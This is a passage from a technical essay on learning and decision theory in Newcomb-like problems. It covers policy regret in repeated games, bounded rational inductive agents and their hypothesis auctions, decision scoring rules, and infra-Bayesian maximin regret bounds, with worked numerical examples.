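The numbers are the row player's rewards. The column player always gets 1, and plays c after a and d after b, much like the copying predictor. If the row player always plays a, she earns 3/4 per round. Switching to b would earn her 1 for one round and 0 after that, so this is a policy equilibrium. It is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because b would earn her more if the column player kept playing c.

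### Opponents who hold a grudge

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) find policy regret still too narrow for repeated games in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In their version, two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, get 0.6 each, even though their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

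Policy regret compares the learner only with fixed actions, which excludes strategies such as tit-for-tat. Bounded memory is also a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose an opponent remembers only the last round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in it. If the learner defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and his own defection then makes him defect again, and so on forever. As a function of the learner's actions, his behaviour has unlimited memory, so a learner that defects once to see what happens can never restore cooperation.

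Liu and colleagues therefore propose Repeated Policy Regret, which compares the player with strategies that may react to the history and change over time. They prove that no algorithm can keep it low in general unless these alternative strategies change slowly and both they and the opponents have imperfect memories. They model imperfect memory as fading exponentially at a rate γ. If we fix the last L rounds, older events can reduce the probability of any action by at most a fraction γ^(L+1), which is about 0.1 per cent when γ = 1/2 and L = 9.

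This condition excludes the opponent with the grudge, because any action he ever takes must have nonzero probability after every history, so he would sometimes have to forgive. It also excludes strict tit-for-tat, but allows a version that occasionally makes a random move.

The guarantees for practical algorithms need stronger assumptions. One such algorithm reduces a simplified form of the regret, in which the player deviates in only one round at a time. Its guarantee in a two-player game requires γ to be at most 1/8. The formula with L = 0 then implies that no history can lower the probability of an opponent's move by more than an eighth compared with any other history, which rules out opponents that play anything like tit-for-tat.

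### Predictors of the present choice

A predictor in a Newcomb-like problem need not react to past actions. If a perfect predictor forecasts each day's choice separately and ignores what the player did before, policy regret compares only the choices within each day. A player who always takes both boxes then has a regret of 9 per day if the prediction changes with the choice, and none if the contents of the boxes stay fixed. The definition of policy regret does not specify which comparison is right.

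Policy regret corrects the counterfactual only for the effects of earlier actions. These are ordinary causal effects, so the correction is compatible with both decision theories, which still differ on the present choice.

The example by Oesterheld and colleagues, in which action 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and action 2 pays p/4 more, shows how much this can matter. Under full feedback, multiplicative weights updates p from the rewards of both actions, so the actions it draws affect neither p nor later rewards. The environment is therefore oblivious to the learner's actions, and policy regret again equals external regret. With the learning rate used earlier, this regret adds up to only about 1.4 however long the learner plays, yet the learner's reward falls to 0.25 per round when it could have had 0.75.

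Policy regret can also be high when the learner could not have known how to do better. An Exp3 learner cannot distinguish the earlier environment, which runs a copy of Exp3, from one that reads the probabilities of whatever learner it faces, because both give a reward of 1 − p(a) for action a. In the environment with the copy, always taking A would earn almost 1 per round. In the environment that reads the learner's real probabilities, it would earn nothing, and no policy can earn more than the 1/2 that Exp3 gets. Whether Exp3 has policy regret therefore depends on how the environment would respond to a different learner, which Exp3 cannot learn from its own experience.

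### Comparing policies with the responses they would bring

A newer definition deals with environments that read the policy. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games that consist of many episodes, each with H steps. The learner and an opponent see only partial signs of the game's true state. The opponent's behaviour in an episode depends on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. Let V(π, g) be the expected reward of policy π when the opponent behaves as g, and let g(π) be the behaviour the opponent settles into if the learner keeps using π. The policy regret over T episodes is then

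max over π of Σₜ [V(π, g(π)) − V(πₜ, gₜ)],

where πₜ and gₜ are what the two players really did in episode t. Performative regret makes the same comparison for a deployed model. In the example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a learner that always takes action 2 now has a regret of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per round, as it should.

Arora's algorithm works in stages:

1. It collects all models of the game and the opponent that fit the data so far almost as well as the best one.
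2. It picks the policy that promises the highest reward under any of these models.
3. It follows this policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent's response can settle.
4. It continues with the same policy and records the results. The limit is 2 episodes in the first stage, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, but it stops early if the data refute the model that made the policy look good.

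The early stop is essential. Without it, the algorithm could commit itself to a poor policy for a constant share of all episodes.

Arora proves that the policy regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. A matching lower bound holds even when the opponent always does the same thing, because the learner still has to find out which option is best. The regret grows more slowly than the T^(2/3) rate for environments with bounded memory because the rules of the game and the opponent's way of responding, though unknown, stay the same, so the learner can learn them without switching policies as often.

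The result assumes that the true game is among the models the learner considers, and that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state within a few steps. It also assumes that the opponent's memory is limited to m policies or fades at a steady rate. For example, if each episode multiplies the weight of the past by 0.9 and there are a million episodes, the learner has to wait about 145 episodes after every change of policy.

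The opponent's response must also change smoothly with the learner's policy, as far as the opponent can observe it. A predictor who fills the box with probability p meets this condition, but Nozick's predictor violates it by leaving the box empty for anyone who randomises. A player certain to take one box gets the million, while a player who takes one box with probability 0.999 finds it empty. A learner that tries policies close to certain one-boxing would therefore get no evidence that certainty earns the million.

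Finally, the theorem bounds the number of episodes, not the amount of computation. Choosing the most promising policy is intractable in general, since planning in a partially observable environment is very hard even when the learner knows all its rules. Arora suggests drawing one plausible model at random and planning for it, which may be easier, but no one has yet proved a comparable guarantee for this method against adaptive opponents.

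## Bounded inductive rationality: testing hypotheses by what they promise

Every measure of regret compares the learner's reward with a reward it did not receive. Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality that uses only the learner's actual rewards. An agent that meets this standard is called a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA).

The agent faces a long sequence of decisions. In each round, it chooses from a finite set of options, which may change between rounds, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

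Oesterheld and colleagues also want a standard that agents with limited computing power can meet. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6. The standard theory of rational choice just requires the agent to work out the digit and choose accordingly, which no computer can do. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. A BRIA need not do this at first, but it must learn to over a long series of similar bets.

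### Estimates, promises and records

In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. It considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that also output an option and a reward estimate. The set might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit. The option is the hypothesis's recommendation, and the estimate is its promise. Hypotheses are like the experts in Exp4, except that those experts don't estimate rewards.

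A BRIA has to meet two conditions.

**No overestimation.** Write eₜ for the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ for the reward it received. As the number of rounds T grows, the average overestimate

(1/T)·Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ)

must fall to zero or below.

**Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without a reason. To go on rejecting the hypothesis forever, it needs evidence from tests, which are rounds in which it took the recommended option. If M is the set of tests and hₜ is the promise in round t, the hypothesis's record is

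record(T) = Σ (rₜ − hₜ), over the rounds t in M up to T.

In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must go to minus infinity.

A series of bets on the digits of π shows how the conditions work together. In each round, one option pays the value of a new digit far into π's expansion, and the other pays a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that only had to avoid overestimating could always estimate 0 and choose either option.

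We can now add a hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. It keeps its promise in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least 0.3 and 0.6 in alternate rounds. We can also add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests yield 0.5 on average, so its record rises, and the agent must also estimate at least 0.49 in almost every round. (The promise is slightly below 0.5 so that bad luck can't keep pushing the record down.) Since the agent must not overestimate, it must earn an average of at least (0.49 + 0.6)/2 = 0.545. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the required average approaches 0.55. To earn that, the agent must nearly always take the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.6.

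Hypotheses can also specialise by promising nothing in rounds where they have no good advice. Suppose one hypothesis earns 0.9 in odd rounds, another earns 0.9 in even rounds, and each earns 0.1 in the rest. Either alone would earn 0.5 on average, so a learner that earns 0.5 has no regret compared with either. A BRIA has to earn 0.9 if both hypotheses promise what they can earn in each round.

### An auction between hypotheses

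To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some virtual money, called its wealth.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

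A hypothesis that promises too much loses money each time it wins and soon can't bid high. A hypothesis that promises too little keeps its money but is outbid by more accurate ones. In an interview with Filan for the *AI X-risk Research Podcast*, Oesterheld says that the agent ends up following the highest bid among the hypotheses that keep their promises.

The allowance gives a good hypothesis another chance after a run of bad luck. Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount over time, but the average total the agent hands out per round must go to zero. For example, hypothesis i could receive 1/(n·i²) in round n.

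The proof that this agent doesn't overestimate tracks the hypotheses' money. Whenever the agent's estimate is too high, the winning hypothesis loses the difference. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so all the money lost must come from allowances. The total overestimate is therefore at most the total allowance. With the allowance just given, this bound is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

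Coverage has a similar proof. If the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid but lost the auction, so it had less money than it promised. But its allowances add up to infinity, so a hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must have lost almost all of that money in rounds where it won the auction and the reward fell short. Those rounds are its tests, so its record goes to minus infinity.

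The auction needs only slightly more computing power than the hypotheses. If the hypotheses may use t² steps in round t, the agent needs t² multiplied by a factor that grows without limit but as slowly as one likes, because the agent can start with a few hypotheses and add others over time. Filan recalls that the published algorithm for logical inductors takes something like doubly exponential time. Oesterheld explains that a logical inductor has to search for prices that fit the traders' responses to those prices, while the auction only has to find the highest bid.

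However, every BRIA needs more computing power than its hypotheses. If the agent ran within the same limit as they do, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not about to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but could never test it.

### The auction in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor foresees every choice correctly. Taking one box gives a reward of 0.75 and taking both gives 0.25, as in the earlier example. Taking both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing would give a reward of 1, but this never happens.

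The agent considers two hypotheses. One recommends taking one box and promises 0.75. The other recommends taking both boxes and promises 1, as if the opaque box were sure to be full. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.1/t in round t.

| Round | Wealth of one-boxing hypothesis | Its bid | Wealth of two-boxing hypothesis | Its bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
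| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both boxes | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | One box | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | One box | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.43 | One box | 0.75 |
| 84 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.7502 | 0.7502 | Both boxes | 0.25 |
| 85 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | One box | 0.75 |

In round 1, the two-boxing hypothesis pays 1 and gets back 0.25. It then has too little money to compete until its allowances raise its wealth above 0.75, in round 84. It wins again then but loses more money, and its next wins come around rounds 12,400 and 1.8 million. Each test lowers its record by 0.75, so the agent has good reason to keep rejecting it. The one-boxing hypothesis always gets back exactly what it paid, and the agent's average reward approaches 0.75.

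The agent never asks what reward it would have received for taking both boxes in round 2, when the opaque box was full. Another hypothesis could recommend taking both boxes and promise only 0.25. Taking both boxes would deliver that reward, but the agent would hardly ever have to consider the hypothesis, because it promises less than 0.75.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer works in the same way. A hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1 receives 0 in every test, while one that recommends the safe option and promises 1/2 always receives 1/2. The agent therefore learns to choose the safe option.

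The auction also solves the five-and-ten problem. In that problem, a hostile trader could undervalue the $10 bill at no cost, because the market refunded the bets. In the auction, no hypothesis can bet that another's promise is too high; it can only outbid the other, and then it has to pay. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and accurately promises a reward of 1 will therefore eventually win.

In simple cases like these, a BRIA does what evidential decision theory recommends without calculating conditional probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as an advantage, since they know of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign such probabilities in Newcomb-like problems. A causal decision theorist can object that the criterion counts whatever reward follows the choice, and so does credit the one-boxing hypothesis with money its advice did not put in the box.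 Anyone who thinks that a rational person facing the boxes once should take both is therefore unlikely to find the criterion persuasive.

### Rewards that a BRIA is sure to earn

These examples are cases of a general theorem. Suppose that in every round t, some option pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that a program within the hypotheses' time limit can identify that option and calculate Lₜ. Then, in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.

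The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends the option and promises Lₜ. Its record never falls below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate is therefore at least Lₜ in all but finitely many rounds, and since the agent doesn't overestimate, it earns at least that much on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues read this theorem as protection against schemes for extracting money. In the Adversarial Offer, for example, the buyer can always keep his money by declining both boxes. A BRIA in his place would learn not to lose money on average, without having to randomise or needing a theory of what the other box would have contained.

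A similar theorem covers options with random rewards. If an option's rewards are independent draws with a mean that the hypotheses can calculate, a BRIA earns at least that mean on average. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the mean. By the law of large numbers, testing them yields more reward than they promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting them.

The theorem also holds for rewards that only look random to the agent, such as remote digits of π. Looking random means that no program within the agent's time limit can pick out in advance a set of rounds whose average reward differs from the mean. The agent's computing power matters because the agent chooses when to test a hypothesis. If it could foresee the digits, it could test the hypothesis only when the digit was going to be 0, and so ruin the hypothesis's record.

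### Why hypotheses have to make promises

A simpler rule is to try various policies and follow the one with the highest average reward so far. This is the law of effect mentioned earlier, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that it can fail badly when the decisions differ from round to round.

In their example, the agent chooses a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number. The other takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. Suppose the list is 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds.

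| Policy | Reward in odd rounds | Reward in even rounds | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Smallest number above 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the agent happens to test the first policy only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, it observes averages of 0.4 and 0.6, so it will prefer the worse policy.

Promises make the comparison fair, because the first policy can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. An agent that takes the 0.6 in even rounds, and estimates 0.6, is rejecting a promise of 0.9. It can't justify this with tests from odd rounds, because the policy promised only 0.4 there and delivered it. The agent eventually has to accept the policy's advice in even rounds too.

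One could instead require the agent to test all policies on similar decisions, but it may not know which similarities matter. Testing one policy in odd rounds and the other in even rounds would be fair if the two kinds of list appeared in no particular order. But every deterministic testing schedule is unfair on some sequence of decisions. Random testing would solve the problem, but it requires a source of randomness independent of the environment, which Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to assume.

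### Predictors that read probabilities

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from the theorem on guaranteed rewards that BRIAs learn to take one box. This is correct if the predictor forecasts the action itself. But in their example against regret minimisation, the predictor reads the probability p of taking one box, and taking one box gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2.

This makes no difference for a deterministic agent, because whenever it takes one box, p is 1 and the reward is 0.75, so the theorem applies. The auction is deterministic as long as its hypotheses are. But if the agent chooses at random, the reward for taking one box may be barely more than 1/4, and the theorem guarantees no more than that.

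The criterion then allows a very poor result, as the following example, which is not a published result, illustrates. An agent considers three hypotheses. The first recommends one box and promises 0.75, the second recommends both boxes and promises 1, and the third recommends both boxes and promises 0.25. In round t the agent takes one box with probability 1/t, using a random draw that the predictor can't foresee, and it always estimates its reward as 0.25.

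- It never overestimates, because every reward is at least 0.25.
- It almost surely takes one box infinitely often, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. In late rounds, though, one box pays only slightly more than 0.25. Each test then lowers the one-boxing hypothesis's record by nearly 0.5.
- It takes both boxes in almost every round and receives about 0.25, so the record of the hypothesis that promised 1 also goes to minus infinity.
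- The third hypothesis never promises more than the agent's estimate.

This agent meets both conditions, yet its average reward approaches 0.25, the same as that of a no-regret learner.

The auction can have the same problem if its hypotheses have access to hidden random numbers. Suppose a rival hypothesis uses a coin toss that the predictor can't see. On heads it recommends both boxes and outbids the one-boxing hypothesis, and on tails it doesn't bid. Now p is 1/2, so one box pays 0.5 instead of 0.75, and both boxes pay 0.625. The one-boxing hypothesis loses 0.25 each time it wins the auction, although its promise was accurate until the rival appeared.

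In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld objects that regret minimisation judges only the actions a learner takes and ignores how it randomises. I think the same is true of the BRIA criterion when the agent randomises. The remedy is to make the agent choose between policies, as in the earlier section on learning the rewards of whole policies. If "take one box for certain" is an option and the agent chooses between options deterministically, that option always yields a reward of 0.75 and the guarantee holds again. "Take one box with probability 0.1" can also be an option, and the theorem on random rewards applies to it.

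Even a deterministic agent faces a similar problem if the predictor forecasts only its usual behaviour. If the agent usually takes both boxes, the opaque box will be empty whenever the agent tests one-boxing. The agent then receives less than the one-boxing hypothesis promised, so the test misleads it just as exploration misled Garrabrant's agent. A BRIA can learn to one-box only if the predictor also foresees its tests.

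### Cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

When two learners play a game, each is part of the other's environment. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, no-regret learners end up defecting and get 0.2 each, although they would get 0.6 each if both cooperated. Suppose also that if only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.

A BRIA that plays against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate. The same hypothesis wins both auctions, so the players always make the same move. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1 gets 0.2 whenever it wins, while one that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6 gets 0.6. The agents consider only the current round's reward, so the threat of later punishment does not explain their cooperation.

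Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games. If playing the possible pairs of moves in certain proportions gives each player more than she could guarantee herself with a single fixed action, then there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to those proportions as one likes, whatever hypotheses they consider. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies because it gives each player more than the 0.2 she can guarantee herself by defecting. Conversely, the theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that every BRIA with at least the simplest hypotheses earns no less than her guaranteed amount in the long run.

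The proof constructs the two agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both could always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 96 per cent of the rounds without testing any hypothesis. In the other 4 per cent, one player tests every hypothesis that recommends a given move and promises more than 0.5, while the other player defects. Each player tests each move in a quarter of these rounds. Each tested hypothesis earns at most 0.2, so its record falls by at least 0.3 each time. Mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6, so each averages at least 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.576, which is more than the estimate of 0.5. Both agents therefore meet the criterion while cooperating almost all the time.

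The construction depends on close coordination, because each player has to defect exactly when the other is testing. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that two separately designed BRIAs would learn to cooperate. Oesterheld tells Filan that in his experiments, with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

Even slightly different agents may fail to cooperate. Suppose one agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting while the other still cooperates. The hypothesis gets 1 and keeps its promise. A hypothesis could bring this about by basing its recommendation on something the other agent doesn't see, such as the value of a pixel in an image of a wall, which is Oesterheld's example. If hypotheses can make their recommendations independent of the other agent's auction in this way, cooperation breaks down and the players end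 up in a Nash equilibrium. For this reason, different versions of the paper prove different results. The published version contains the folk theorem, but its conclusion says that the theory justifies Nash equilibrium play and lists as an open question whether the frequencies of play converge to such equilibria.

The folk theorem also allows very one-sided outcomes. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. No fixed action guarantees either player anything, so two BRIAs may settle into a pattern where one of them wins only 1 per cent of the rounds. A no-regret learner would win at least half, because against any sequence of moves, either always playing heads or always playing tails wins at least half the rounds. A BRIA has the same guarantee only if one of its options is to toss a coin that its opponent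 can't predict. The average reward from that option is 1/2, so the theorem on random rewards applies.

### Slow learning and short-sighted choices

Both conditions concern only the long run. A BRIA may do anything in its first million rounds, and Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove a bound like Exp3's, which limits regret after any given number of rounds. According to Oesterheld, the speed of learning depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets enough money and how much the agent spends on testing bad ones.

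These two aims conflict. Suppose an established hypothesis accurately promises 0.4, and the tenth hypothesis on the list recommends an option that pays 0.8. The tenth starts with no money and needs more than 0.4 to win its first auction. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), it needs about 10¹⁷ rounds to save that much. A larger allowance of 1/(√n·i²) reduces the wait to about 430 rounds, but it raises the bound on the average overestimate in the first 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 to 0.033, because bad hypotheses also receive more money to lose.

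A BRIA never stops testing hypotheses. The share of rounds in which it takes the best option approaches 100 per cent, but it still has to try any hypothesis that keeps promising more. Oesterheld points out to Filan that it will therefore occasionally follow completely disastrous advice. A logical inductor can avoid this, because it can give a new trader a tiny amount of money and watch its predictions without acting on them. Advice about actions can't be tested this way, because someone who ignores the advice to exercise more never finds out whether it was right. The criterion therefore doesn't solve Demski's problem of the button that destroys the world, since a BRIA will eventually press the button if some hypothesis keeps promising a high reward for doing so.

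The agent's short-sightedness can do just as much harm. In the earlier example, the predictor copies the player's last choice, the opaque box holds 10 when it is full, and the transparent box holds 1. (Dividing all rewards by 11 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1.) Taking both boxes is sure to pay 11 after a day of one-boxing and 1 after a day of two-boxing. If a BRIA takes one box on a share f of the days, these guaranteed amounts average 1 + 10f. By the theorem, it must earn at least that much. But its actual average is only 1 + 9f, so f has to go to zero. A BRIA whose hypotheses can depend on yesterday's choice therefore ends up taking both boxes almost every day, as a no-regret learner does.

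If each decision covered ten days instead of one, the agent would learn to one-box, for the same reason that batches lower policy regret. Oesterheld similarly suggests that in tasks made up of separate episodes, the agent could choose a policy for a whole episode at once. In a task that never starts over, hypotheses could promise the discounted total of all future rewards and receive the money gradually. He hasn't worked this out in detail. A hypothesis with a good plan for a hundred steps couldn't promise the plan's full value, because a worse hypothesis might outbid it halfway through.

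### Decision auctions and other ways of paying for advice

The auction grew out of a problem in economics. A firm facing a decision asks an expert what to do and what will happen if it follows the advice. The firm sees only the result of the action it takes, so it can base the expert's payment only on that result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments give the expert an incentive to answer both questions honestly.

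Rewarding experts for accurate predictions can lead to bad advice. Suppose the best action has four equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under the Brier score, a standard formula for scoring predictions, an expert who predicts honestly expects to score 1/4 if the best action is taken and 1 if the bad one is. He will recommend the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict.

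Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the payment must amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. An expert who owns shares wants the firm to do well. If the firm sells them at gradually rising prices, an expert who expects each share to be worth $0.60 will buy until the price reaches $0.60, which reveals what he expects. If the firm also rewards him for predicting anything else about the outcome, such as how uncertain it is, it gives him a reason to recommend the wrong action. When there are several experts, the firm must not let any of them profit from the project's failure by betting against it.

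The auction between hypotheses, which Oesterheld calls a decision auction, follows the same principle. The winner pays its bid and receives the whole reward, so it profits only if its advice earns more than its bid.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed running a separate prediction market for each action. The firm takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets in the other markets. As in the five-and-ten problem, a trader can then make a good action look bad without losing money.

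*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues, 2014) repairs such markets by having the firm choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. The firm then divides each score by the probability of the action it took, as Exp3 does with rewards, so it learns about all the actions and not only the recommended one. But it must sometimes take an action that it expects to be bad. The paper also studies an alternative that avoids this problem, in which the firm asks a single expert for a recommendation.

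Unobserved outcomes are still a problem in recent work on advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring fails when someone always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action, because the advice then determines which predictions anyone can check. Besides random choice, it lists several remedies, including Hudson's 2024 proposal to score experts jointly so that one expert's gain is another's loss.

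*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) studies which outcomes an expert's forecast should distinguish. In its example, a firm chooses between two actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.70 and fails badly with probability 0.05, while the second succeeds with probability 0.75 but fails badly with probability 0.20. The first is better given the full forecast, but the second looks better if the report doesn't separate minor from major failures. The firm takes only one action, so it can't tell afterwards whether the expert left out something important about the other.

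## Measuring regret against a guaranteed value: the infra-Bayesian approach

The BRIA criterion does not use regret. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, keep regret but change its benchmark. They compare the learner's reward with the reward it could have guaranteed itself if it had known certain facts about its environment.

Their paper is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that the two have been developing since 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner divides its belief between complete descriptions of the environment, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these descriptions is true. A real environment is too complex for that, not least because it contains the learner itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only some properties of the environment and leaves the rest open. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction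 To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, mention a sequence in which every other bit is 0. A learner can discover this and use it, even if it can never predict the remaining bits. (Diffractor is Appel's pseudonym, and Vanessa is Kosoy.)

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly a learner can do when none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose one action always gives more reward than another. A learner takes the worse action as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. Suppose also that under every hypothesis, each observation depends only on the current action and chance. Then under every hypothesis the pattern almost certainly breaks soon, so the learner has low regret. But if the observations in fact always alternate, the learner takes the worse action forever.

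### A benchmark that the learner could have secured

In each round the learner takes an action a, makes an observation o and calculates its reward r(a, o), which is between 0 and 1. For each action a, a hypothesis M specifies a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. Appel and Kosoy call such a set an imprecise belief, and require it to contain every mixture of its members. The environment may use any distribution in the set, and may choose a different one in each round depending on everything that has happened so far.

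The value of an action under M is its expected reward in the worst case:

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)].

The maximin value is the highest of these, maxₐ f(a). The learner's regret over T rounds is

Regret(M, T) = max over environments allowed by M of (T·maxₐ f(a) − E[Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ)]).

Suppose M implies that the average reward is 0.5 for action A and somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9 for action B. The worst-case rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, so the maximin value is 0.5 and the benchmark for 100 rounds is 50. A learner that always takes A has an expected total reward of 50 and no regret. A learner that always takes B may get as little as 20, so its regret is 30.

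Now suppose B in fact yields 0.9 in 60 of the rounds and 0.2 in the other 40, for a total of 62. The learner that always took A has an external regret of 12, but its maximin regret is still zero because nothing in M guaranteed that B would yield more than 0.2.

A learner usually considers several hypotheses, and more than one may be true. Let M′ be the same as M except that B's reward is at least 0.7, which makes the maximin value 0.7. If B's reward is in fact at least 0.7 in every round, a learner with low regret under both hypotheses has to average almost 0.7. It therefore has to try B, and return to A if B's rewards are too low. As Appel and Kosoy point out, such a learner gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The BRIA theorem on guaranteed rewards is similar, but it does not bound how long the learner will take.

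The new benchmark also removes the difficulty with the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A suitable hypothesis is that the safe option pays 1/2 and the risky one pays anything from 0 to 1. The maximin value is then 1/2, so a program that always plays safe has no regret against this benchmark and doesn't need to randomise, although its external regret is 1/2 per round.

Appel and Kosoy have a technical reason for not measuring regret against the best action in hindsight. In a robust Markov decision process, each action in each state has a set of possible distributions over the next state, and an adversary picks one of them. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that for some of these processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. With two actions per step, there are about a million possible action sequences over 20 steps, and an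 adversary may be able to reward only one of them. The theorem does not apply to regret against the maximin value.

The benchmark uses only the reward that the hypothesis guarantees for an action after any history, so it also avoids the question of what reward another action would have produced in a particular round.

### How fast the regret can shrink

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action would lead to. In each round, it chooses its action probabilities so that any hypothesis under which the learner could earn much more than it expects also makes predictions noticeably different from that estimate. The learner therefore either has small regret or gets information that helps it tell the hypotheses apart.

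The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well this can work. It is roughly the regret that can remain while a hypothesis's predictions differ from the learner's estimate by at most ε. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for hypotheses that give each action a single distribution. When a hypothesis gives a set of distributions instead, Appel and Kosoy count it as close to the estimate if the estimate lies almost inside the set.

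The estimates come from a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds disagree with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep making money forever, so in the long run the odds have to agree with every true hypothesis. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, which announced the results, notes the close connection to Garrabrant's logical inductors.

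The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an action pays at least 0.7, the action really pays 0.8, and the odds imply 0.9. These odds are consistent with the hypothesis, so its bettor can't correct them, but the pessimist can.

With N hypotheses, the market's total squared error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001, this bound is about 14.5 with a thousand hypotheses and 21.4 with a million, so adding hypotheses requires little extra data. The bound on regret then depends on the coefficient. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If it shrinks only as √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4), while the corresponding lower bound is only of order T^(1/2). Despite this gap, with good enough estimates the bounds determine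 whether regret can grow more slowly than T by some fixed power.

For a robust Markov decision process with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret of order

H·√(S³AT),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that in at least one of the environments a hypothesis allows, the expected total reward from any point in an episode onwards is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The improvement may take a long time to appear, because the new bound depends more strongly on the number of states. If we ignore constants and rescale the rewards in the same way, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes.

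### Learning Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail by playing them

Before infra-Bayesianism existed, Kosoy argued that learners with incomplete hypotheses would handle many Newcomb-like problems well. In her comments on Finnveden's post, she objected to decision theory's usual approach of giving the agent a model of its problem and asking what it should do. Agents have to learn their models, and she thinks a type of model means little without a method for learning it.

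Suppose a predictor forecasts each choice correctly, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 1. The learner needs only the hypothesis "whenever I take one box, I get 10". This hypothesis doesn't specify how the predictor works or what taking both boxes would yield, but it guarantees 10 per round. A learner with low regret under it has to take one box nearly every time. The hypothesis "whenever I take both boxes, I get 11" would guarantee more, but it proves false whenever the learner takes both, because the learner then gets only 1.

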